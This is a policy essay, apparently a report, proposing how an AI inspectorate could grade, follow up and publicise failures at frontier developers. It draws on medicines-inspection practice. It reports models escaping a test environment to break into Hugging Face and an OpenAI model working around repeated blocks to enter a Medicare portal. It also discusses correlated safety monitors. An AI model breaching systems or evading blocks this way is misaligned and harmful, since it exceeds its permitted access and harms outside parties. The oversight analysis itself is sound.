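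METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic let this criticism stand in the same month it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which counts in favour of the arrangement.

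An inspector enforcing SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would start with the same two documents. It is debatable whether "not yet by a factor of 2" is misleading when the best estimate is just below two, but without the private version nobody outside Anthropic would have known to ask.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to take part. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz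 thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo announced plans to send six people for four months to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo had recommended this method in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It also suits an inspectorate, because each claim is specific enough for inspectors to try to disprove.

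OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. By December, Apollo was complaining about the scope. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If so, Apollo will struggle to test its third claim, which concerns internal use across the company.

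Transluce published the terms of its access to OpenAI in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can also read selected alignment tests, many transcripts of earlier training and test runs, and documents that set out OpenAI's safety arguments. They can request more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

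The most important restriction is that Transluce may not publish any results about unreleased models. The models in the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents were both still in development, so Transluce couldn't have published its findings on either under these terms. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is not a public authority.

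Altman's pledge is hard to reconcile with these terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

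### Will employees talk to outsiders?

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

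Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company may have good reason to punish an employee for mishandling secrets, even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator, and OpenAI signed its agreement with METR five weeks later. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Engineers who are unsure what they can safely tell an evaluator will probably say less.

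The November terms set clearer rules but keep OpenAI involved in assessors' contact with its employees. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Assessors can ask for permission to speak to more people. Under another rule, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

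Requiring confirmation protects readers from rumors, and medicines inspectors also look for records that support what staff tell them. An approved list of contacts is much harder to defend, because the company may prefer to leave off the employee with the most important concern, and that person can't raise it with Apollo in confidence.

### How this compares with a medicines inspection

The table compares the evaluators' terms with the powers and practice of medicines inspectors.

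| Point | Outside evaluators in 2026 | Medicines inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | By invitation; companies could leave the spring pilot silently | By law; obstruction is a crime in Britain, as is refusal in the United States |
| Choosing the subject | Agreed with the company beforehand | The inspectors choose, and can widen the scope during the visit |
| Records | Close to what the company's own risk team sees at Anthropic; selected material at OpenAI | All safety documents and databases, including the originals |
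| Talking to staff | About 15 interviews at Anthropic; a list of approved contacts for Apollo at OpenAI | The staff who do the work, the responsible person and, if necessary, a senior executive, though not always in private |
| Choosing the visitors | OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team | The authority sends its own inspectors |
| The written report | The company can have confidential material removed | The company can correct misunderstandings, but the authority receives the full findings |
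| If the company refuses | The evaluator can usually say so in public | Prosecution, or in the United States a ban on selling the drug |

The evaluators have had more time than drug inspectors usually get. METR's assessment at Anthropic took roughly 140 working days, while a typical pharmacovigilance inspection takes at most 20 inspector-days. METR used that time to study a question that no inspector could settle in a week. Its assessment was heavily redacted but named the company, whereas the MHRA's annual reports describe failures without naming the firms responsible.

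The medicines regulator, however, sees everything its inspectors found and can act on it. The published terms at Anthropic and OpenAI include no provision for giving the removed evidence to a public official. Anthropic's concern about helping rival developers is a reason to keep evidence out of a public report, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a regulator bound by confidentiality. A law could let companies redact the published version while requiring evaluators to give the regulator the whole report. This requirement could naturally apply first to the evaluators the state would assign under California's AB 1.

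Evaluators and inspectors also look for different things. METR, Apollo and Transluce have mostly asked how dangerous the models are and whether the company's tests and monitors would reveal the danger. None of their exercises set out to check whether the company had reported its incidents on time, or whether staff had completed each promised risk assessment before using a model. Those checks require less AI expertise and far fewer days, but they require access to records that a company may not want to show.

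## Grading findings as critical, major or minor

METR's assessments end with a judgement about how risky a company's models are, whereas a medicines inspection produces a list of separate failures. In Britain and the EU, inspectors grade each failure as critical, major or minor. Companies use the grades to decide what to fix first, and regulators use them to decide how strongly to respond.

### What the three grades mean

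The definitions below come from MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report April 2021* (2023). A failure that matches any one entry in a row can receive that row's grade.

| Grade | Patients' rights, safety or well-being | Public health | The rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Adversely affects them | Poses a potential risk | Serious violation |
| Major | Could potentially affect them adversely | Could potentially pose a risk | Violation |
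| Minor | Would not be expected to affect them adversely | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A company can therefore receive a critical finding without having hurt anybody, because a potential risk or a serious violation is enough.

The wording doesn't separate the grades very well. Something that "poses a potential risk" is hard to tell from something that "could potentially pose a risk". Read literally, the last column also makes every breach of the law or guidelines at least major, which would leave almost nothing for the minor grade. Inspectors evidently don't read it that way, since more than half of the findings in the same report are minor.

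Module IV, the EMA's guidance on companies' own audits, uses the same three grades but also bases them on how fundamental a weakness is and how much of the system it affects. A critical finding is a fundamental weakness that damages the whole safety system or affects patients. A major finding is a significant weakness in a process, or a fundamental weakness in part of a process that harms the rest of it. A minor finding is a weakness that affects only part of a process. For example, a company that forgets to search one medical journal for a month has a weakness in part of a process. If its database can't separate serious cases from harmless ones, every task that relies on the database also fails.

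### What critical findings have concerned

Companies have often received critical findings for failing to look for new risks. MHRA (2015) reported seven such findings in the year to March 2015. Some companies had not searched their data for new side effects, while others had left out some of the data or taken far too long to evaluate the results. Some had ignored a major finding on the same subject from an earlier inspection. When companies did the work, some found new signals and had to update their product information.

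Even more findings that year were about out-of-date safety information. MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report April 2018* describes a company that had released many batches with leaflets more than nine months out of date. Many of the leaflets left out new warnings or serious side effects. Another company received a critical finding about its leaflets, and when inspectors returned in 2021–22, it was still packing old ones and had an old one on its website.

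Inspectors have also given a critical finding because they could not tell whether a company was complying. In 2018–19 the company gave them lists from its safety database that were incomplete and contradicted each other. Without reliable lists, the inspectors couldn't check its case reports, its periodic reports or its search for new risks. An AI developer that couldn't produce a consistent list of its incidents would put inspectors in the same position.

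A finding from 2021–22 concerned something similar to a misleading risk report. A company had sent the EU's drug safety committee an interim report on a study of one of its medicines, and the committee had decided to end the study because of that report. Inspectors visited a clinic in the study and found that it had never used a data-collection tool that the study plan required. The interim report had not been open about how clinics used the tool and left out some of the outcomes the study was supposed to count.

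Several lesser failures can also add up to a critical finding. At another company in 2018–19, inspectors found problems with data, written procedures, performance measures, the supervision of an important contractor and the tracking of corrective work. They combined these into one critical finding about the quality system, partly because the company already knew about some of the problems and had not addressed them.

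### The FDA classifies the whole inspection

*A global Approach to Classification of GMP Deficiencies?*, an article on manufacturing inspections, points out that the FDA does not grade each failure as critical, major or minor. An FDA inspector who has seen possible violations leaves the company a list of observations on Form 483 at the end of the visit, with the most significant first. The form is not the agency's final decision. Companies usually reply within 15 working days so that the FDA can consider their answer before it decides whether to send a warning letter.

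The FDA then puts the whole inspection into one of three classes:

- No action indicated means that the inspector found nothing objectionable, or nothing serious enough to pursue.
- Voluntary action indicated means that the inspector found objectionable conditions, but the agency doesn't plan regulatory action and leaves the company to correct them.
- Official action indicated means that the agency will take or recommend regulatory action.

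Official action indicated was the outcome that became more common during the FDA's trial of short-notice inspections in India.

A single class gives outsiders a simple answer, but it hides how many problems an inspection found and how serious they were. A company with one worrying observation and a company with 12 trivial ones could both end up in the middle class. With only half a dozen frontier developers, people would also quickly treat the classes as a ranking, and every developer would fight hard over its place.

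The timing of the American form is still worth copying. Inspectors could leave an ungraded list of findings at the closing meeting and grade them back at the office. The company could start fixing the problems right away, and nobody would bargain over grades at the meeting.

### What raises or lowers a grade

The most detailed public method comes from factory inspections. In its guidance on classifying manufacturing deficiencies, PIC/S (2019) has inspectors ask whether a failure has produced a harmful product or created a significant risk of one. If the evidence is clear, the failure is critical. Fraud and falsified data are critical too, whatever the product. Otherwise, inspectors choose a provisional grade and then consider whether to move it up or down by one level. (The lowest grade is called "other", as it is in Health Canada's *Risk classification guide for drug good manufacturing practices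 observations (GUI-0023)*.)

A high-risk product can raise the grade. Poor air filtration, for example, is normally a major failure but becomes critical in a factory that makes sterile medicines. The grade can also rise if managers failed to spot and reduce a danger to patients, or if several related failures together meet the definition of the higher grade.

Repetition can raise a deficiency's grade, but not automatically. Under the PIC/S method, the company must also have seriously failed to find or fix the cause, or there must be another aggravating factor, such as unreasonable delay in corrective work. Inspectors should also understand why the problem came back. Under the simpler rule in TGA's *GMP deficiencies*, the Australian medicines regulator can upgrade a deficiency that the company has not fixed by the follow-up inspection. British inspectors also raised the grade for the company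 that failed to submit periodic safety reports for four active substances. They had given it a major finding at the previous inspection, when reports for two substances were missing.

Inspectors can lower a finding's grade if the product is low-risk or if a second system would catch the error. PIC/S gives the example of a factory that stores printed packaging in a disorganized way. Staff could easily pick up the wrong box, but the disorder is less dangerous if a camera checks every finished package.

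PIC/S also says a finding's grade may be lowered because of the company's corrective action, even if that action is only planned. This is harder to justify, because a plan written after the inspection did not protect anyone before it, and a company that is good at writing plans could get less severe grades than one that is good at engineering.

### Do inspectors grade alike?

Medicines inspectorates publish how many findings they gave each grade, but very little about whether two of their inspectors would give the same finding the same grade. PIC/S wrote its guidance to make grades more consistent between countries, which suggests they were not consistent enough before. The guidance isn't binding, and inspectors can still consider the context and the site's history.

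The number of findings is a poor substitute for their grades, although using it would avoid the problem. In 2023–24 the Australian regulator, the TGA, carried out 14 pharmacovigilance inspections, found five to eight deficiencies in each, and saw no correlation between the number of deficiencies and their severity. The count also depends on how inspectors write the report, since they often group several failures into one finding. The four mishandled alerts in the invented visit to Alder could be recorded as four minor findings or as one major finding about how Alder handles alerts.

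Restaurant inspections offer better evidence on consistency. Daniel Ho's *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017) describes an experiment in which pairs of food inspectors in the Seattle area visited restaurants together and assessed the same conditions separately. They disagreed 60% of the time. Discussing the differences seemed to make inspectors more consistent afterwards. A kitchen is probably easier to judge than a drug company's safety system, so there is little reason to expect medicines inspectors to agree much more often without similar practice.

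PIC/S runs joint visits, in which inspectors from different countries inspect the same site and compare their approaches. It also wants inspectors to tie each deficiency to a specific rule, which at least means they grade the same thing.

An AI inspectorate could measure agreement cheaply by having two inspectors grade every finding separately before they discuss it. It would need to allow for luck. If two people handed out grades at random in the MHRA's 2021–22 proportions (3.6% critical, 42.6% major and 53.8% minor), they would agree about 47% of the time:

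0.036² + 0.426² + 0.538² ≈ 0.47

Inspectors who agreed on 75% of findings would therefore be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Critical findings are also so rare that inspectors could disagree about every one and still agree on most findings overall.

### Proposed grades for AI developers

None of the AI laws described earlier grades findings this way, so the definitions in this table are only a proposal. A severe risk here is one named in the law or the developer's own framework, such as a model helping with biological weapons or breaking into other people's computers.

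| Grade | Proposed definition |
|---|---|
| Critical | The failure caused serious harm or left a severe risk with no working safeguard, or the company falsified or hid evidence about a severe risk |
| Major | The failure weakened or disabled a safeguard against a severe risk, but another tested safeguard still worked; or it seriously delayed an important report or decision |
| Minor | The company missed a requirement, but no safeguard became weaker and no important report or decision suffered |

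Inspectors could raise a grade by one level if a failure returned after the company reported it fixed, or if managers knew about the failure and did nothing. They would not lower a grade because the company was lucky or promised to do better.

The definitions also need a rule for missing information, on which the medicines precedents conflict. PIC/S lets inspectors choose the lowest grade when they don't know enough to justify a higher one, but the MHRA gave its highest grade to the company whose contradictory lists stopped inspectors from checking anything else. The grade should depend on who caused the gap. The company should get the benefit of the doubt if the inspectors ran out of time, but the gap should count against a company that failed to keep a record it had a duty to keep.

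### Six cases

The table applies the proposed grades to three invented cases and three public ones. The public cases are graded as if the law clearly required companies to contain models, monitor them and report incidents, though such a law did not exist everywhere these events took place. These grades are also based on public accounts, and an inspector with access to the companies' records might change them.

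| Case | Known harm | Proposed grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: Birch lets 900 employees use a new model for five weeks before testing whether it can help make biological weapons | None | Major | Filters that Birch had recently tested were on throughout |
| Invented: an Alder manager lets four researchers copy a model's weights to a less secure server for a weekend, without written approval | None | Major | The copy was encrypted, and the logs show no other access |
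| Invented: one of ten test alarms at Alder goes to a mailbox that nobody reads | None | Major or critical | Careful inspectors could disagree |
| Public: Anthropic counts a missing survey answer as a "no" in the evidence for a risk report | None | Minor | Later evidence supported the conclusion |
| Public: OpenAI models escape a test environment and break into Hugging Face | Intrusion and stolen login credentials | Critical | Containment failed and another company was harmed |
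| Public: an OpenAI model gets into a Medicare portal | Unauthorised access, with no sign that it reached patients' records | Critical for the access, major for the late notice | Nobody noticed for almost two months |

Suppose Birch runs its missed evaluation and learns that the model doesn't help with biological weapons. The inspectors' finding should stay major, because for five weeks nobody at Birch knew that. If Birch had released the model to the public without filters, the finding would be critical even with the same evaluation result.

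The undocumented exception at Alder closely resembles an unapproved deviation from instructions in a factory, which PIC/S lists as an example of a major deficiency. If Alder's framework allowed exceptions and the manager had recorded the reason and the extra protection, there might be no finding.

The survey error is minor because correcting one answer would not have changed what Anthropic did. METR's broader complaint about inadequate evidence would be a separate, probably major, finding if a law required adequate evidence for claims about catastrophic risk.

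### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's researchers had an internal model look into public spending on medicine. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said at a press conference that the model met repeated blocks there too and looked for ways around them (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

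In its notice to Services Australia, OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It had also created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had deleted data, taken passwords or kept a way back in. The portal holds non-sensitive statistics, such as spending figures.

An inspector who graded only the harm would struggle to call this incident critical. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, concluded that the incident mattered more for what it revealed about the country's preparedness than for its immediate effects.

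Judged by the safeguards that failed, however, the breach is a critical finding under the proposed definitions. OpenAI acknowledged that the model lacked the protections it applies to its public products (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). The model could reach the internet, and it kept going when websites refused its requests. No control stopped it from breaking into a government server or alerted anyone in time. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed until the company searched through what Information Age describes as billions of past runs.

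OpenAI made the search only after another break-in. If the model had found patients' records and posted them online in June, the search in August might have identified the patients, but too late to protect them. OpenAI could argue that the search was itself a safeguard and that it worked, but this delay weakens that argument.

The late notice should be a separate finding, because it has a different cause and needs a different fix. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, 29 days before it emailed Services Australia. During that time, the people running the government server were unaware of a security hole that OpenAI knew about. The government's review found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate.

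This finding is major rather than critical because the model's access had apparently ended long before. OpenAI can fairly be blamed for sending the notice to a public inbox, but not for how often Services Australia read it.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026. In early October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described new internal measures to a parliamentary committee (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Such measures could lower the grade under the PIC/S method but not under the proposal, which would have inspectors record them and check later whether they worked.

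### Where two careful inspectors would differ

The test alarm for one of Alder's models went to an unread mailbox. Suppose that model was good at hacking but ran on a network with no route to the internet. Alder had tested the network's isolation in January, before training the model further in April.

One inspector grades the finding major rather than critical because the alarm itself worked, changing the address takes a minute, and a second safeguard, the network barrier, had passed its test.

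Her colleague grades the finding critical. He doesn't count the barrier as a working safeguard because nobody had tested it against the more capable model produced by the April training. He also points out that one failure in ten suggests about four of Alder's 43 monitored models have the same problem.

Both have read the definitions correctly. The definition of a major finding requires another *tested* safeguard but sets no limit on how old the test can be. The inspectors could ask Alder to repeat the test that afternoon. If the barrier failed, the finding would be critical. A pass would be less conclusive, because Alder might have strengthened the barrier since April.

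For now, it would be better to let a third inspector decide this case and to keep both sets of reasons on file. After a few years, those records would be more useful to inspectors than any definition. The inspectorate could instead decide that a test expires whenever a model has further training. That would settle this case, but it would punish developers for tiny updates that make no difference.

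### Grading disasters that have not happened

A medicines inspector who finds an outdated leaflet can usually identify the harm it could lead to. If the missing warning concerns liver damage, for example, doctors know roughly how often the drug causes it and how bad it gets. The worst harms people fear from AI, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, have not occurred, so AI inspectors have to judge the severity of a finding from the safeguard that failed.

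Medicines inspectors sometimes do this too. In 2021–22 the MHRA inspected a company that was about to launch a drug that required a pregnancy prevention programme. The company planned to run the programme with the system it already used for a related drug. Inspectors found that this system was breaking rules because it had too few staff, and that no written procedures explained how it would handle more work. They gave the company a critical finding before the new drug went on sale in Britain, because they had no assurance that the system would work.

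This precedent is useful but incomplete. The inspectors only had to forecast whether the system would fail, because the type of harm was already well understood. An AI inspector often has to estimate the type of harm as well.

Inspectors could end up grading every finding as critical, because with enough imagination they can connect almost any lapse to a catastrophe, and the developer can't prove that the catastrophe wouldn't happen. To help prevent this, inspectors should have to write down, for each critical finding that doesn't involve actual harm or dishonesty, which named risk the safeguard was there to prevent and why nothing else would have prevented it. If the catastrophe also requires a second, working safeguard to fail, the finding is major at most, unless there is another reason to raise it.

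That makes it important to count safeguards properly. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of a model's attempts to do something forbidden. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of attempts. But if a company built both monitors on the same model, they may miss the same attempts, which would make the pair hardly better than one alone. Inspectors should ask for a test of both together before they let the second monitor lower a finding's grade.

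Grades would also depend on how capable the model is, just as a factory's grades depend on what it makes. A broken filter for questions about viruses matters little if the model can't answer them usefully. But most evidence of what a model can do comes from its developer, and the developer's failings would be graded as less serious if its tests made the model look weak. Inspectors should therefore check the most important capability tests before relying on them, or ask an outside evaluator to repeat them.

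The inspectorate can eventually use incidents to test its grades. Whenever it learns of an incident, it could look up whether inspectors had already found the failure behind it and what grade they gave. If serious incidents repeatedly result from failures that inspectors had graded as minor, the definitions of the grades need to change.

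## Following up findings and counting repeats

Once inspectors have graded their findings, the company must correct each problem and remove its cause, under a plan known as corrective and preventive action. A plan can seem sound and still fail, so inspectors also need to go back, check whether problems have returned, and count how often they do.

### From the report to an agreed plan

Suppose an AI inspectorate applied the MHRA's procedure to two findings from the invented visit to Alder. It would grade the failure to monitor three research models as critical, because the models were good at hacking and nothing else would have stopped them from reaching the internet. It would grade the mishandled alerts as major.

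The MHRA gives a company 25 working days to reply to an inspection report. The company should analyse the cause of each finding, assess its impact further, and propose actions with due dates. The inspectors also need time to write the report, so Alder's plan could arrive ten weeks after their visit. For that reason, they had already raised the three models while they were there.

Corrective action deals with the problem, and preventive action stops it from happening again. MHRA's *Guidance for Formulating Responses to GCP Inspection Findings* (2026), written for clinical trials, uses the example of an organisation that had never tested its procedure for recalling a trial drug. The procedure didn't require a test, so the organisation changes it (preventive) and carries out a mock recall under the new version (corrective).

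To address the critical finding, Alder switches on the monitoring and searches the old logs for anything the three models did while unmonitored. It finds that the gap arose because researchers could start a model without telling the safety team. Alder changes its scheduling software so that a model without monitoring gets no computing power.

Alder's first reply on the alerts is weaker. It blames human error and promises to retrain the engineer. The inspector sends this back, as a medicines inspector probably would. MHRA's *GMP Inspection Deficiency Data Trending 2015*, which covers factory inspections, gives the example of a company that blamed human error without considering that staff had no procedure for the task. Alder looks again and finds that engineers were under pressure to clear alerts quickly, and that one person could close an alert without giving evidence. The new form requires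 a link to the test plan and a second signature.

An AI developer may want its own model to write its reply to inspection findings. According to MHRA's *Use of AI for GxP inspection responses* (2026), AI tools may help, but inspectors will treat a superficial or generic plan as a weakness in the company's quality system, whether or not it used AI to write the plan.

The MHRA issues a final report and closes the inspection once the lead inspector is satisfied with the company's plan, even if the work is unfinished. An AI inspectorate would do better to keep each finding open until the company sends evidence that the work is done. Alder could try to start an unmonitored model and show that the software refused it. It could also trace 59 randomly chosen alerts from those newly closed, the same sample size as in the earlier section.

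### When the fix fails

The MHRA's Compliance Management Team, an internal group without statutory powers, considers every critical finding. It may also consider a major finding if the company's reply is still inadequate after two rounds of review, or if the company's management culture or record of failed fixes suggests that the problem will become critical. The team can refer a case to Inspection Action Group 2, which advises the agency's directors. Grounds for referral include a significant risk to public health and an unresolved critical finding.

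The group has most often recommended an early re-inspection. The MHRA says it usually finds adequate progress when it returns, but that some companies need another re-inspection and a minority go back to the group. The group may then call in senior managers to discuss the consequences, and the MHRA can also charge the company for the extra time.

For serious or persistent failures, the agency can issue an infringement notice. Its page lists only one, to Omega Pharma in October 2013, and the MHRA has since confirmed that the company took the required measures. This may be because companies nearly always comply before that stage or because the agency is reluctant to issue notices, but the published record doesn't show which.

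The FDA names companies much earlier. If a company's answer to the Form 483 doesn't resolve significant violations, the agency can send a warning letter, which it publishes. The company normally has 15 working days to reply. If it still doesn't comply, the FDA can ask a court to seize products or order the company to stop. The agency generally closes a warning letter only after verifying the corrections, often by inspecting again.

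A foreign manufacturer also risks an import alert, which lets border staff detain its products without examining them. To get the alert lifted, the company has to show it has fixed the problem. Import alerts on drug makers mostly follow manufacturing violations or refused inspections rather than late side-effect reports. An American AI regulator couldn't use one against a developer in California, but the European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model could work much the same way against developers based outside the EU.

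### Tracking repeats

To recognise a repeat, inspectors need a consistent way to label findings. The MHRA sorts them into topics such as risk management, with subtopics such as safety communication. But the MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report April 2016* acknowledges that its inspectors sometimes label findings by cause and sometimes by symptom. If poor quality management leads a company to overlook a side effect, inspectors could put the finding under quality management one year and signal detection the next, and so miss the repeat.

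An AI inspectorate could avoid this by giving each finding two codes, one for the process that failed and one for the cause. Inspectors should choose the cause code themselves, because a company could describe each cause so narrowly that no failure ever counted as a repeat.

Inspectors should also use the previous report to plan the next inspection. After a critical finding, MHRA inspectors return mainly to check the actions the company agreed to take. For AI developers, every critical and major finding should stay on the plan until inspectors have seen the fix working.

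A first failure may be one team's mistake. If it recurs after the company reported it fixed, the company's method for investigating and fixing problems has failed too, which casts doubt on its other fixes. Inspectors should therefore record a second finding, against the quality system. MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report April 2019* describes nine major findings of this kind in one year, for faults such as plans that didn't address the cause and actions long past their due date. MHRA's *GCP inspection metrics 2019–2020* reports that clinical-trial inspectors went further, combining unfixed major findings with new ones into a critical finding.

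The MHRA has published some information about repeat findings, but no recurrence rate. In the three years to March 2022, it made 15 re-inspections because of earlier critical findings. It reported that three critical findings from these re-inspections repeated an earlier finding, one in the first year and two in the third. MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report April 2020* lists none for the second year. In the first-year case, a company had still not fully introduced educational materials about the risk of overdose, although the medicine had been on sale for more than two years.

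This is not a 20% recurrence rate, because one re-inspection can cover several earlier findings. The annual reports don't include the number of findings inspectors re-examined, the number that returned as major or minor, or how long the fixes took. The latest report listed in MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance inspection metrics, 2009 to present* covers the year to March 2022.

### Working out a recurrence rate

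The recurrence rate is the share of re-examined findings that have returned:

recurrence rate = findings that returned ÷ findings re-examined

Suppose an inspectorate has closed 40 major findings. Inspectors have re-examined 30 of them, and 9 had returned. The repeat rate is 9 in 30, or 30%. Dividing by 40 would give 22.5%, which assumes that none of the ten unexamined findings had returned. If all ten had returned, the rate for the whole set would be 19 in 40, or 47.5%.

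Inspectors who mostly go back to companies they distrust will get a higher rate than inspectors who choose findings at random, so the inspectorate should say how it chose the 30.

The rate also depends on what counts as the same finding and how soon inspectors check again. In this invented table, inspectors check the same 30 findings three times, and a finding that has returned stays in the count.

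| What counts as the same finding | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same process, cause and model | 2 (7%) | 4 (13%) | 4 (13%) |
| Same process and cause, any model | 3 (10%) | 9 (30%) | 12 (40%) |
| Same process, any cause | 6 (20%) | 15 (50%) | 20 (67%) |

An official who wanted to look successful could report 7% from the same inspections that a critic could use to report 67%. The middle row is the most useful because it measures whether companies remove the causes of problems. The bottom row also counts new problems that the old plan was not meant to prevent. The inspectorate should choose a definition and an interval before it sees the results, and keep to them.

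The top row stops rising after 12 months because by then the companies have retired most of the models involved. A finding tied to a retired model can't return, so a developer could improve its score just by releasing new models.

### When the model is gone before the inspectors return

In the 12 to 18 months before a re-inspection, an AI developer may replace the model, the monitoring software and the team. Inspectors should therefore track the process and the cause behind each finding.

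Suppose a third inspector graded Alder's unread alarm mailbox as a major finding, caused by nobody updating the list of recipients when staff left. A year later, Alder has a new model and new monitoring software, and alarms go to chat channels. The inspectors find that one of these channels belongs to a team that broke up in the spring. This counts as a recurrence because the process and cause are the same, even though Alder calls it a new problem in a new system.

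Sometimes a company replaces a process before inspectors check whether the problem has recurred. Alder, for example, might transfer the job of reading alerts from engineers to an AI agent. Time pressure on engineers could no longer cause mistakes, but the agent might make different ones. The inspectors should mark the old finding "replaced before a check", leave it out of the recurrence rate, and inspect the new arrangement from scratch. They should also publish how many findings end this way, because a company could otherwise keep repeat findings off its record by constantly reorganising.

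Earlier checks would leave fewer findings in that category, and they needn't be full inspections. In 2023–24 the TGA re-inspected one company just to verify that its changes after a critical deficiency had worked. The MHRA has piloted remote follow-up of significant findings, according to *MHRA Good Pharmacovigilance Practice inspection metrics and findings*, a blog post by the consultancy QbD Group. At Alder, inspectors could repeat the ten test alarms in an afternoon, about three months after the fix and again when the next major model arrives.

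### Do tougher penalties for repeat offenders work?

The best numbers come from air pollution enforcement. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can label a plant with serious or repeated violations a "high priority violator". The plant then faces more inspections and higher fines until it has resolved every outstanding violation. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) covers 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013. The table gives the paper's averages for a single quarter, counting plants with no fine as zero.

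| | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Chance of a fine | 0.15% | 2.75% | 11.9% |
| Average fine | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer used these data to estimate how plants weigh the cost of cleaner equipment against the cost of inspections, fines and the label, and then simulated other penalty systems. In the version published in 2020, they estimated that without escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same total fines, and that keeping the damage constant would require fines 519% higher.

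In the earlier version, though, making fines rise even more steeply had little further effect. Fixes also failed quite often. A high priority violator that had invested in cleaner equipment in one quarter still had a 25% chance of keeping the label at the end of the next. All the figures for alternative systems come from a model, because the EPA didn't try those systems.

New York's RAISE Act already triples the maximum penalty after a first violation, but even the higher sum wouldn't worry a large developer much. The researchers estimated that the label alone was as bad for a polluting plant as a fine of $10,900 a quarter. AI developers might likewise dislike extra inspections and a public record as a repeat offender more than the fine.

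### Does publicity work?

In 2009, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, began issuing press releases in most of its regions about inspections that led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. It didn't announce the cutoff, so companies had little chance to stay just below it. Matthew Johnson, one of the researchers who studied OSHA's targeting, could therefore compare workplaces near a company fined just above the cutoff with those near a company fined just below it.

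Johnson (2017), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found that a press release led to 73% fewer violations at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Those workplaces also had fewer serious accidents. The effect on other sectors was close to zero. In the published version, Johnson (2020) estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The 2017 version put the number at 40 or more, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions.

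The evidence that the named company itself improved is weaker, because few such companies had another inspection that Johnson could use. Publicity also seems to have worked through employees. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that workplaces improved only where unions were strong. Customers can react too, as when Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after a press release about the manufacturer's safety violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy.

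Few AI researchers belong to a union, but the best ones can easily find work at a rival, which may give them similar influence. Frontier developers also watch each other closely. But they are in the news every day, so one more critical story would probably matter less to them than a story in the local paper did to a poultry plant in Georgia. I expect publicity to help, but by much less than 73%.

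### A minimal public register

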